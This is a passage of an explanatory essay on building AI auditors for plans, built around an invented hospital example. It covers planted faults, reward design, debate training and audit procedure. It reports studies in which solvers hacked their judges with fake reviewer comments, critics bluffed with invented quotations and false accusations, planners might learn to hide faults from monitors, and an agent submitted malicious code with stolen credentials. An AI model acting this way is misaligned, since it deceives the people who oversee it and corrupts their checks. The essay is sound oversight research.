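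Here is one invented pair for each fault. As before, the managers will pay up to 0.7 million for each minute cut from the average wait.

| Fault | Sound version | Faulty version | Correct finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation | The plan predicts waits of 32 minutes for A and 40 for C. Trials at similar hospitals, in the supporting files, gave the same waits. | The plan makes the same predictions, but the trials gave 41 and 45 minutes. | The simulator overrated A's lead. The extra 4 million buys 4 minutes, not 8, so C is the better choice of the two. |
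| Manipulative framing | The plan lists A, C and D. | The plan lists only A and C, though D is in the planner's log. | The plan leaves out D, which the managers would prefer to both. |
| Single point of failure | One backup's contract names a different cloud provider from the other two services. | The contract names the same provider. | One provider's outage would stop all three services. |

In the first and last pairs, both versions have the same plan and only the supporting files differ. An auditor that judges by the plan's tone will do no better than chance on these pairs.

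The developer should check that each planted fault does real harm. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), the researchers planned to reverse the effect of a factor in a medical model, then discovered that the factor had almost no effect. They replaced it and set a minimum effect for planted reversals. The earlier calculations for the shared provider and plan D already show that the faults in the hospital pairs matter.

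The process of planting a fault can also leave traces that reveal it. In the same medical study, error messages from the auditor's tools exposed the layer of software that added the flaws, until the researchers noticed and hid it. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) describes bugs planted by GPT-4 next to a comment that reads "Here is the bug". A model editing a hospital plan could leave a subtler trace, such as one paragraph in a different style. To look for traces, the developer could train a small classifier on the edited passages alone, without the supporting files. If it can pick out the faulty versions of contracts that differ only in the provider's name, it is detecting something other than the fault.

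*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) offers a way to make planted faults more realistic. It reversed real bug fixes and trained a model on the results, so that the model learned to introduce bugs like those programmers make. Organisations that keep drafts of their plans could do something similar. If a hospital board once made a supplier move its backup to another provider, undoing that correction recreates a fault that a real plan had.

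The scoring has to be strict about what counts as finding the fault. *Tampered ML* (2026) plants a methodological flaw in one of two research designs and gives full credit only if the critique identifies the altered element, what is wrong with it and why that matters. A general worry about the same element doesn't count. By that standard, "the plan depends heavily on suppliers" would fail, while "all three services run on one provider, so one outage stops them all" would pass.

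### Sound plans, including suspicious ones

If every plan in the training data has a fault, the auditor can learn to report one every time. *PreciseCoder* (2026) shows this in models that repair code. After training on faulty programs with a reward for passing tests, a model with 4 billion parameters left only 19.3% of correct programs unchanged, down from 30.6% before training. A reward for precise edits raised this to 48.0%, even though the training data still contained no correct programs. The choice of reward can therefore partly make up for a lack of fault-free examples, but even the better model changed more than half of the correct programs.

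An equal number of sound and faulty plans is a reasonable starting point. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) uses this balance for code. A program copied correct solutions, made one small change to each copy, such as swapping a plus for a minus, and kept the copy only if it failed a test that the original passed. This produced 7,358 bugs with almost no human effort. In training, the researchers repeated each correct solution as many times as it had faulty copies, so always answering "faulty" would be right only half the time.

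However, a plan without a planted fault isn't necessarily sound. CriticGPT found real problems in answers that a person had called flawless, and an unaltered hospital plan could easily contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Comparing the altered and unaltered versions helps here too. If the auditor raises the same objection to both, the objection can't be about the planted fault, so a person should check it. If the objection is right, the developer can correct both versions.

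Some of the sound plans should look suspicious. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which plants bugs in machine-learning code, includes decoys, changes that the researchers confirmed had no effect on the result. Useful decoys for the hospital data might include:

- a plan that the planner picked from 10,000 candidates, but whose predicted wait matched a later trial
- an option that is worse than another on cost and wait, which the plan openly labels as a fallback
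- two scheduling services with the same brand name that run on separate providers.

Without such examples, an auditor could learn that a long search or a shared brand name is itself a fault.

### Splitting the data

Both versions of a plan must go in the same set, either training or test. If the auditor is trained on the sound hospital plan and tested on the faulty one, it may detect the change from memory. *Honesty Is a Race* separates its data by programming problem, so all copies of a solution stay together.

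That prevents cheating, but it tests the auditor only on familiar kinds of fault. To find out whether the auditor has learned something more general, the developer should leave whole categories of fault out of training and test the auditor on them.

| What is new in the test | Example |
|---|---|
| Only the plans | Another hospital plan with a shared cloud provider |
| The fault type | Services that share a data feed, when training covered only shared providers and passwords |
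| The subject area | A school transport plan, when training covered only hospitals and procurement |
| The planner | Plans by a model whose plans never appeared in training |

Earlier studies suggest a drop in each of the last three rows. CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among its planted bugs. The detectors that Jiang and colleagues trained to spot manipulation of customers also did worse on a type of vulnerability missing from their training data. In *FLAWS* (2025), models inserted errors into machine-learning papers, and GPT-5's errors were generally harder to find than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Faults might likewise differ between planners, so an auditor trained on one planner's plans might learn to detect only the faults typical of that planner.

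The developer should change one category at a time, so that a drop in recall has a clear cause, and then run a final test in which all three are new. Each test set needs to be fairly large. With 100 faulty plans and 70% recall, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way, so a 5-point drop between two sets could easily be chance.

### Planted and natural faults

Even a careful split can't show how well the auditor will do on natural faults if all the test faults are planted. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He et al., 2022) trained a small model on planted bugs and found that it was almost perfect on new planted bugs. When the researchers replaced those with real bugs from public code, recall dropped by 56%. Precision fell to 3% when they also added enough correct code to match real projects, where correct programs can outnumber buggy ones by about 2,000 to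 1. Modern models are far more capable, so the drop would probably be smaller today. The researchers got better results by training first on many planted bugs and then on a few hundred real ones mixed with a large amount of correct code. Developers of plan auditors could use their scarce historical plans in the same way, as long as they keep some back for testing.

Planted faults also tend to be confined to one place. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports this as a limit of CriticGPT, which dealt with errors that a reviewer can point to, while real mistakes can be spread across an answer. The errors in over-optimised plans may often be spread out in this way. If A made eight slightly generous assumptions, each taking 1 minute off its predicted wait, none would look like a fault, but together they would account for its whole 8-minute lead over C. An auditor won't learn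 to add up such errors from pairs that differ in a single fact.

In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared planted bugs with accidental ones. They told a coding agent either to break a program or to add a feature, and from the feature attempts they kept those that happened to break something. Claude Sonnet 4 could fix 54.6% of the deliberate bugs but only 41.4% of the accidental ones. GPT-5 showed a similar gap, though the weaker GPT-4o did slightly better on the accidental bugs. The accidental bugs may have been harder because they came from much larger changes, and the comparison measured fixing bugs rather than finding them. The accidental bugs were also better training material, since a model trained on them did 2% better than one trained on about twice as many examples from other bug sets.

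The same approach could produce over-optimised plans without anyone planting the fault. The developer would have a planner optimise against a crude simulator, then run its highest-scoring plans in a more detailed one. Plans that lose their advantage there would serve as faulty examples, and the rest as sound ones. These won't be exact pairs, so they would supplement the planted faults rather than replace them.

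The biggest difference, though, comes from selection. An auditor might catch 70% of faulty plans, while a planner writes ten faulty plans and submits one that a copy of the auditor has passed. If the auditor's misses are independent, at least one of the ten will pass 97% of the time. The planner doesn't need to intend this, since any process that keeps the plans that pass has the same effect. Recall on a test with randomly planted faults would still be 70%.

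McAleese and colleagues saw something similar with hard problems from programming contests. They sampled ChatGPT many times to get both correct and incorrect solutions, then asked people to pick the correct one from a pair. CriticGPT-style critiques did not significantly help them choose. The researchers suspect the critic was at a disadvantage because finding the solutions had taken far more computing power than writing the critiques.

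Developers can narrow the gap by planting faults adversarially, as CriticGPT's programmers did, and keeping those the current auditor misses. They have to repeat this as the auditor improves, because it may begin to catch faults it used to miss. But people can plant only faults they can think of and describe, and a more capable planner may produce others.

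## Rewarding the auditor and training it against a planner

Once a developer has plans with known faults, it can use them to train the auditor with reinforcement learning. The auditor audits a plan, a rule scores the audit, and training makes high-scoring audits more likely. The auditor learns whatever earns points, so a poorly designed rule can produce a useless auditor.

| What earns points | What the developer needs | How the auditor can game it |
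|---|---|---|
| A correct verdict | Plans labelled faulty or sound | It relies on irrelevant clues, or calls a faulty plan faulty for the wrong reason. |
| A correctly located fault | A description of each fault | It lists every fault it can think of, or words one so vaguely that it fits many plans. |
| An improved revision | A planner that revises the plan, and a way to score the result | It proposes changes that raise the score without improving the plan. |
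| A persuaded judge | A judge | It uses length, confident language or false claims that the judge doesn't check. |

### Why alarms alone make a bad reward

Suppose the auditor earns a point for objecting to a faulty plan and nothing in any other case.

| | Plan is faulty | Plan is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor objects | 1 | 0 |
| Auditor approves | 0 | 0 |

Objecting never earns less than approving and sometimes earns more, so the auditor can maximise its reward by objecting to every plan without reading it. In the invented test with 100 faulty and 100 sound plans, the auditor flagged 80 of the faulty ones and would earn 80 points, while an auditor that objected to every plan would earn 100.

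Giving the auditor a point for each sound plan it approves fixes this. The first auditor approved 85 sound plans, so it now scores 165, while the one that always objects still scores 100. The fix relies on the balanced training set described in the previous section.

The developer can also charge for false alarms. Suppose a correct alarm earns 1 point, a false one costs $c$ points, and approving earns nothing. If the auditor thinks a plan is faulty with probability $p$, objecting earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average, which is above zero when

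$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 1$, the auditor should object when a fault is more likely than not. With $c = 0.25$, it should object when the probability of a fault is above 20%, which would suit hospitals that lose far more from a missed fault than from an hour spent checking a false alarm.

A verdict reward still gives the auditor points for the ten faulty plans on which it named the wrong problem. Rewarding it only for naming the right fault removes those points and leaves it with 155. But if the auditor may report several findings per plan, it can list everything on its checklist and get the point whenever one item is correct. A penalty for each wrong finding discourages this. By the same formula, a penalty of 0.2 points makes an extra finding worth reporting only if it has more than a one in six chance of being right. The penalty shouldn't be much higher, because the auditor also incurs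 it for reporting real faults that are missing from the developer's list.

### Critique-RL: verdicts first, then revisions

Managers can use a finding that locates a fault, but a developer may also want findings that help the planner repair the plan. Critique-RL, the October 2025 method from the previous section, trains the critic but not the second model, the actor, which revises its answers. Xi and colleagues first tried three rewards based on whether the answers were right.

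| Original answer → revised answer | Reward for a right revision | Reward for the change | Reward for corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward rules in the first two columns give the critic the same incentive, because the difference between them depends only on whether the original answer was right, which the critic can't change. Both produced the timid critic described earlier, and the third produced the aggressive one. Under the third rule, the penalty for spoiling a right answer is only a fifth of the reward for repairing a wrong one, so the critic gains by pushing for changes even when the answer is probably right.

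With each of the three rewards, the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognising the other kind. Xi and colleagues suggest that this was because the rewards depended on the actor's answers and not on the critic's own verdict. A revision is indirect evidence about that verdict, since an actor can ignore a good critique or reach the right answer after a bad one.

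Critique-RL therefore has two stages. In the first, the critic earns $r_{\text{dis}} = 1$ if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. In the second, training maximises

$$r_{\text{refine}} + \beta_1 r_{\text{dis}} - \beta_2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $r_{\text{refine}}$ is 1 if the revised answer is right, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the critic has moved from its state at the end of the first stage. The coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how strongly the second stage preserves what the critic learned in the first.

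On MATH, a set of competition problems, the results for a 7-billion-parameter model were as follows.

| Critic | Actor's final accuracy | Critic's verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – |
| Trained to imitate example critiques | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| Trained with CTRL, an earlier method that rewards revisions | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Trained with Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% |

The order of the stages seems to matter less than having a verdict reward. When Xi and colleagues skipped the first stage with a smaller model, final accuracy fell by only 1 point on MATH and about 3 points on AQuA, a set of algebra questions. The loss was probably small because the second stage already includes a verdict reward.

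The critic did much worse with a stronger actor on unfamiliar questions. Xi and colleagues paired the 7-billion-parameter critic with a 72-billion-parameter actor on TheoremQA, a harder set covering several sciences. The actor's accuracy rose from 21.4% to 23.5%, but the critic's verdicts were right only 46.6% of the time. A critic that rejected every answer would have been right about 79% of the time, because the actor got that share of the questions wrong. Critics trained by other methods scored between 21% and 23%, about what they would get by approving every answer. An auditor faced with unfamiliar plans from a stronger planner might likewise approve nearly all of them.

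The test most similar to auditing a plan was on news summaries, where Xi and colleagues used a reward model's score as the ground truth. The critic predicted that score on a scale from 1 to 10 and earned more reward the closer it came. After training, its average error was about 1 point, compared with 2.8 for an untrained critic, and the revised summaries scored slightly higher. However, the same reward model trained the critic and graded the result, so the test couldn't detect over-optimisation.

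The hospitals would have this problem if they scored revised plans in the simulator, because an auditor could earn points by proposing whatever shortened the simulated wait, including the tricks it is supposed to catch. A safer rule would reward a revision only if it removes a planted fault and adds no new one.

### Training the planner on a weaker auditor's findings

An auditor's findings can also train the planner. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can work even if the critic is much weaker than the model it criticises. Such a critic can help by pointing out that the answer ignores a condition or should cover a boundary case, without having to solve the problem itself.

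The first test involved no training. A strong model answered a question, a weak one criticised the answer, and the strong one revised it. On 60 competition maths problems, criticism from Qwen3-1.7B, which scored only 40% alone, raised Qwen3-8B's score from 71.7% to 75%, a gain of two problems. The gain was larger on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where criticism from a smaller Phi-4 model raised Phi-4's score from 61.6% to 72.1%.

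It isn't clear how much of this came from the critiques, because Jin and colleagues didn't test revision without a critique. They did test bad critiques. Where they could, they picked a critique that had turned a right answer wrong and reused it on other answers. The table shows how often at least one of 16 attempts succeeded.

| Set-up | IFEval | GPQA Diamond (science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 77.8% | 83.8% |
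| Revision after an ordinary critique | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| Revision after a bad critique | 88.0% | 83.3% |

On IFEval, even the bad critiques were followed by a large gain, so much of the benefit may have come from having a second try. But on the science questions, there was no gain when the critique was bad.

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to do without the critic. In each round, it wrote eight answers to every question, the weak model criticised them, and the strong model revised them. The researchers kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and a separate check rated the critique relevant and useful. They then trained the model to write, without seeing the critique, as it would have written after reading it. For a question $x$, a critique $f$ and the part of the answer written so far, $y_{<t}$, training reduces

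$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

Both terms are the same model's probabilities for the next word, without and with the critique. Training moves the first towards the second.

Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 science questions kept out of training, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth. The researchers could identify the peak because they knew the correct answers.

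The filter also relies on correct answers, which weakens the argument that weak critics can help where nobody has reliable labels. For plans, a developer could keep only the critiques that lead the planner to remove a planted fault. Without such a filter, training could pass a weak auditor's mistakes on to the planner.

### Google DeepMind's debate training

All the rewards so far require someone to know the fault or the right answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to train a model without this knowledge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model's verdict serves as the reward. The main danger is judge hacking, in which the model being trained earns a high reward by exploiting the judge's errors.

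The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class both as a solver, which wrote solutions to competition maths problems, and as a critic, which argued against those solutions. Each role had its own prompt, and neither saw the other's reasoning. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was right. Training never changed this judge, which solved about 67% of the test problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it.

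The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver earned its share of the votes, $r$, and the critic earned $1-r$, so six votes out of eight gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic also lost points for exceeding a word limit, which was 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded the solver for being right.

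| What determined the solver's reward | Solver's peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdict after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| The true answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between relying on the judge and knowing the answers, a gain of only 2 points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that the peak is higher with a critic, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. They also pooled four critic runs with different settings, compared them with three runs without a critic, and had only one run with true answers.

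The more important difference came after the peak. To track the judge, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If the judge accepts $a$ right answers and $b$ wrong ones, and rejects $c$ right answers and $d$ wrong ones, then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and guessing scores about 0. Plain accuracy would be misleading. If the solver is right 75% of the time, a judge that accepts everything is 75% accurate, even though its verdicts carry no information. The auditor in the invented 200-plan test has an MCC of about 0.65 at detecting faulty plans.

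Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. The solver learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or an absent critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. In one case it gave the wrong answer to a problem about a secretary typing letters and added imagined reviews in which the critic "can't find flaws", and the judge accepted the answer. During training, the judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

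With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy remained close to its peak. The solver still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it stopped impersonating the judge. In one run with a 100-word limit, the critic pointed out that the minimum the solver claimed was impossible to reach, and the judge correctly rejected the answer. Lasting accuracy matters for plans because hospital managers have no answer key for checking when a planner's training has passed its peak.

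Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the solver learned to hack the judge faster. When the solver had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell more steeply.

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic on only a fifth of the problems, and accuracy on new problems was worse. They concluded that skill at convincing a judge carries over to new problems more easily than skill at solving them, perhaps because the judge makes the same mistakes on every problem while each problem needs its own mathematics. A planner trained on a few dozen hospital plans might therefore learn more about convincing the judge than about planning for hospitals.

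### What the critic learned to do

The solver improved, but the critic learned several bad behaviours. These matter more for a plan auditor because the hospitals want to keep it, whereas Kenton and colleagues wanted a better solver and could discard the critic afterwards.

In early experiments without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues now think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless something restricts the players. The word limits stopped the critic from dominating, but they also leave it little room to explain a subtle error. A finding on the hospital plan has to give the claim, the evidence, the consequence and a test, and a 100-word limit would be tight for that.

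The critic became more dishonest when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and keeping its written verdict under fifty words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and put its accusations in bold or capitals. The judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy close to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply, though the solver also used capitals and accusations.

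Instructions to be fair had no lasting effect. One prompt told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved the same way as a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solution. The payoffs explain this, because a reward of $1-r$ is close to rewarding the critic only for raising alarms. If the critic confirms a correct solution, the judge will probably agree and the critic will earn almost nothing, whereas an objection might win a vote or two.

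Reward also overrode bad instructions in another experiment, where the prompt told the solver to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. During training the solver stopped following the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, presumably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. The effect was weaker for critics. A critic told to mislead a weakened judge was still fabricating errors late in training. Prompts had told these models to misbehave, and Kenton and colleagues leave open whether training would also remove misbehaviour that a model had learned.

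Finally, the critic had difficulty convincing the judge of the truth. The researchers kept the solutions fixed and gave the critic one of two rewards, both based on the true answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when rewarded for its own correct verdicts, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too resistant to changing its verdict. An auditor could likewise detect that plan A is overrated and still fail to persuade the managers.

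Kenton and colleagues describe a similar, concurrent experiment that had a worse outcome. Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on maths problems with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse. Their model could already solve most of the problems, which may be why they restricted how much it could reason. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a more capable model, but their critic at Google DeepMind also dominated the game until they added word limits.

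A solver can improve while its judge gets worse. Suppose the judge now accepts only 20% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The solver is still rewarded twice as often for a right answer as for a wrong one, which may be enough for training a planner. But the judge would be terrible for an audit, because managers relying on it would reject 80% of sound plans.

All this evidence comes from mathematics, where a final answer is either right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues warn that in subjective areas a judge may find it much harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones, and much of a hospital plan is subjective.

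### A fixed or a co-trained auditor

A developer who trains a planner against an auditor has to decide whether to keep training the auditor too. A fixed auditor takes less compute, and the developer only has to measure its recall and false-positive rate once. But the planner may learn to exploit the kinds of flaws the auditor misses. A co-trained auditor can adapt as the planner changes, but it may also learn to hack the judge, and its earlier test results soon go out of date.

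Arcadia Alignment, a research group, compared the two approaches in 2026 without training any models. For each problem its researchers sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a judge scored every pair. They then imitated training by selection. The critic's side picked the critique that most reduced the judge's confidence, and the solver's side picked the solution that scored best after criticism. With unlimited selection, this would choose the solution $a$ that achieves

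$$\max_a \min_c J(a,c)$$

where $J(a,c)$ is the judge's confidence in solution $a$ after reading critique $c$. This is a scored version of the condition that Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018, which asks for an answer that survives every objection.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions and critiques, and a smaller open model judged them. The main experiments covered 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary, unselected critique reversed that drop. Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference on any of the three tasks.

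In one programming problem, a stronger critic found a counterexample that a weaker one had missed. The proposed solution was a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a network. The weaker critique tried several small cases and found that the formula matched each time, but still insisted it was wrong. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. The stronger critique used a network with a centre and two neighbours, where the formula gives 6 moves, and claimed that the true average was 4. The judge's confidence dropped to zero, although the critique's number was also wrong. The true average is 5, because it takes one move to reach the first neighbour and then four on average to reach the second. A plan auditor should therefore do its arithmetic in software, and the judge should be able to rerun it.

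On another problem, the program was wrong, but even the strongest critic couldn't find a case where it failed. Stronger selection among its critiques made the results worse. Optimising a critic can help only if the critic is able to find a good objection.

Arcadia Alignment regards its result on critic training as inconclusive. Few questions could have shown a small benefit, and the estimates got noisier as selection increased. The models wrote without private reasoning, so a critic often raised several false flaws before a real one, which made the judge suspicious. A follow-up analysis posted under the study found that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique usually added little. For a plan auditor, this would favour running several independent audits over searching for the most damaging one.

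The Google DeepMind experiments suggest the opposite. In preliminary tests, Kenton and colleagues found that training with a frozen critic did no better than training with no critic, and they concluded that the solver and critic have to learn together. They give few details of these tests. The results may differ because selection works on one question at a time, while a planner trained with reinforcement learning can find a trick that works on every question. A fixed critic may therefore be enough against light selection but fail against a planner that has had thousands of attempts to learn how the critic responds.

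Co-training has its own drawbacks. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep the two-player game stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver took longer to reach its peak performance. Using one model for both roles saves memory, but learning one role can interfere with learning the other. Co-training a plan auditor also carries the risk of shared blind spots mentioned earlier.

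A steady win rate doesn't show whether a co-trained auditor is still learning, because both sides could be improving equally fast. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each version of the solver against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic. The critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training, and the solver at about 40%. A developer could run the same check on an auditor, but would also need plans with known faults to tell whether a later version wins by finding more faults or by arguing more persuasively.

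For the hospitals, it would be sensible to train the auditor first on matched sound and faulty plans, rewarding correct verdicts and correctly located faults. The auditor could then train against the planner, with some of the matched plans mixed into every batch. On those plans, the true label would determine the reward regardless of the judge's assessment, so the auditor would still be rewarded for correctly calling a plan sound. Nobody has tested this mixture on plans, and the right share of labelled examples is unknown.

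A planner trained against its auditor may learn to hide faults instead of removing them. The developer should therefore keep a second auditor, preferably built on a different model, whose findings don't affect the planner's reward. If the first auditor finds fewer faults over time while the second finds as many as before, the planner has probably learned to hide faults from the first auditor without writing better plans.

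## Running an audit and handling false alarms

A well-trained auditor can still produce a poor audit if it reads the planner's arguments too early or lets the planner talk it out of a correct finding. Whoever runs the audit can reduce both risks by controlling what the auditor sees and when. For the hospitals, a sensible order would be:

| Step | What the auditor receives | What goes on the record |
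|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft options | The managers' original request to the planner | The auditor's own list of options, including doing nothing |
| 2. First verdict | The plan, contracts, data and search log | Findings and a verdict, which nobody can edit later |
| 3. Second reading | The planner's reasoning, if anyone kept it | Any further findings |
| 4. Reply | The planner's answer to each finding | Whether each finding is still open, and why |
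| 5. Decision | Nothing new | The managers' decision, after they have read the whole record |

Step 1 produces the independent list of options that the framing tests need.

The auditor should give its first verdict on a fixed form that puts the evidence before the conclusion. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that rewriting a model judge's rubric helped only up to a ceiling. Taking choices away from the judge worked, for example by fixing the order in which it had to answer. The paper also recommends that mechanical checks overrule the model wherever they apply. If software finds that the plan's costs don't add up, the auditor shouldn't be able to excuse the error.

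### Reading the planner's reasoning

The planner's reasoning can reveal faults that are hard to see in the plan itself, but an auditor that reads a long justification may come to accept it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes this problem in its work on the Hugging Face incident. The investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long.

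METR calls these analysis agents "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and METR didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators struggled to spot-check because the underlying messages made little sense without their context.

METR's analysis agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, a hacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second analysis agent to review the same behaviour, and it suggested that the first had been too harsh, because other agents on the hackers' message board had approved the change.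 METR saw no evidence that either analysis agent was lying, but could not rule out deception in its agents' work.

METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, though no team could have read so much in the time available. A hospital plan is far shorter, and a manager can check each finding in minutes if it cites a page of a contract or a row of data.

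### When the planner replies

The planner's reply can correct an auditor's mistake, and the planner may have documents that the auditor lacks. But the auditor may also drop a correct finding because the reply sounds reasonable.

*Who Audits the Auditors?*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes a small, informal experiment on this danger. It covered 150 cases about procurement, access permissions and disclosures about AI models. In each case the planner had some evidence for its decision, but not enough to satisfy the written policy. The auditor gave a private first verdict, the planner replied in most cases, and the auditor then gave a final verdict. The main measure was how often the auditor objected at first, received no new evidence and still cleared the case, with or without caveats.

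| Set-up | Cases wrongly cleared |
|---|---|
| The planner could not reply | 0 of 25 |
| The planner replied | 12% |
| The planner replied, and the auditor had a reminder to stay independent | 4% |

In one type of case, an AI model had met its overall target but did worse for small businesses, and the policy required the developer to disclose such weaknesses or have an approved remedy. When the auditor spotted the gap, the planner conceded it but argued that the model could be certified if the weakness was disclosed and tested later. In about one case in eight, the auditor then agreed. The post calls this "caveat laundering", because an unmet requirement becomes a caveat, which then serves as permission.

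The comparison with no reply is suggestive at best. If the true failure rate without a reply were also 12%, there would still be about a 4% chance of getting all 25 cases right. With the reminder, all the remaining failures involved disclosures about AI models, especially when the planner could read the auditor's full reasoning. That pattern rests on a handful of cases, but sending the planner only the finding and a request for the missing evidence takes little effort.

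How the auditor receives the reply may also matter. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested eight models, all now out of date, on multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question and then saw another model's argument for a different answer. Seven of the eight accepted the rival answer more often when it came as a user's follow-up message than when they compared the two answers side by side. GPT-4.1 abandoned 23.5% of its correct answers after a follow-up and 13.4% in the side-by-side comparison. The models abandoned the most correct answers, 76% on average, when they were told without an argument that the answer should be a particular letter. The hospitals could therefore have a fresh copy of the auditor compare the finding and the reply side by side.

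Newer models are harder to sway, but how much harder depends on who is applying the pressure. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) gave twelve model configurations from four families the role of an accountant auditing a manufacturer. Each model estimated a figure in the accounts, such as the allowance for unpaid debts. Someone then told it that the estimate was too high or too low, without giving a reason.

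When the client's finance chief pushed for the client's own figure, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never moved towards it. But disagreement from the model's superior shifted the average estimate in nine of the twelve configurations. Disagreement from a colleague of equal rank shifted it in seven, though only three of those results remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A reviewer from another firm also had an effect in seven. Asking the model to confirm the estimate, without disagreeing, hardly moved it in ten. Wang concludes that the models distinguish people with a stake in the outcome from people without one.

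The accounting cases had no known correct figure, so a changed estimate isn't necessarily an error. Still, the results suggest that the managers could sway the auditor more easily than the planner could with a bare assertion. The managers shouldn't tell the auditor which plan they favour, because it might repeat their opinion as if it were an independent finding. They should also keep a record of the whole exchange, because models that changed their estimates usually recalculated the figure from the case file, and most of their explanations didn't mention the person who had objected.

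### When to close a finding

*Who Audits the Auditors?* suggests that when the auditor objects that the plan fails to support a required claim, the objection should stay open until the planner supplies evidence or the auditor withdraws the requirement and explains why. Wang similarly proposes instructing the model to treat a challenge without evidence as a request for evidence, whoever makes it. Neither source has tested its rule, but the accounting models did respond to evidence. When supporting documents came with the client's explanation, all but one configuration moved its first estimates significantly towards the client's figure.

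Suppose the auditor finds that nobody has confirmed the backup scheduling services are independent. If the planner replies that the hospitals will monitor the risk after launch, the finding stays open. A contract naming a separate cloud provider would close it. The auditor could also withdraw the requirement on the grounds that staff can schedule patients by hand for nine hours, which the managers could check.

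One objection in the post is that such a rule is extremely strict. Someone would have to foresee every requirement, which defeats much of the purpose of using a language model. Good reasoning can also justify changing a verdict without new evidence, and it may be unclear whether a different analysis of the same facts counts as new evidence.

This objection matters for the hospital plan. If the auditor had corrected plan A's score but not plan C's, the planner could refute the finding with arithmetic alone. The rule therefore needs another exception, which lets the auditor withdraw a finding in which it identifies a specific error that the managers can check.

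A separate model could decide whether the reply has exposed such an error. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes an adjudicator that scores each challenge and rebuttal. It makes no arguments of its own and isn't shown the personas of the debating models. It rules for one side only if that side leads by a set margin, and otherwise marks the challenge unresolved. In a plan audit, unresolved findings would go to the managers with both sides' arguments attached.

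### One correct flag in seven

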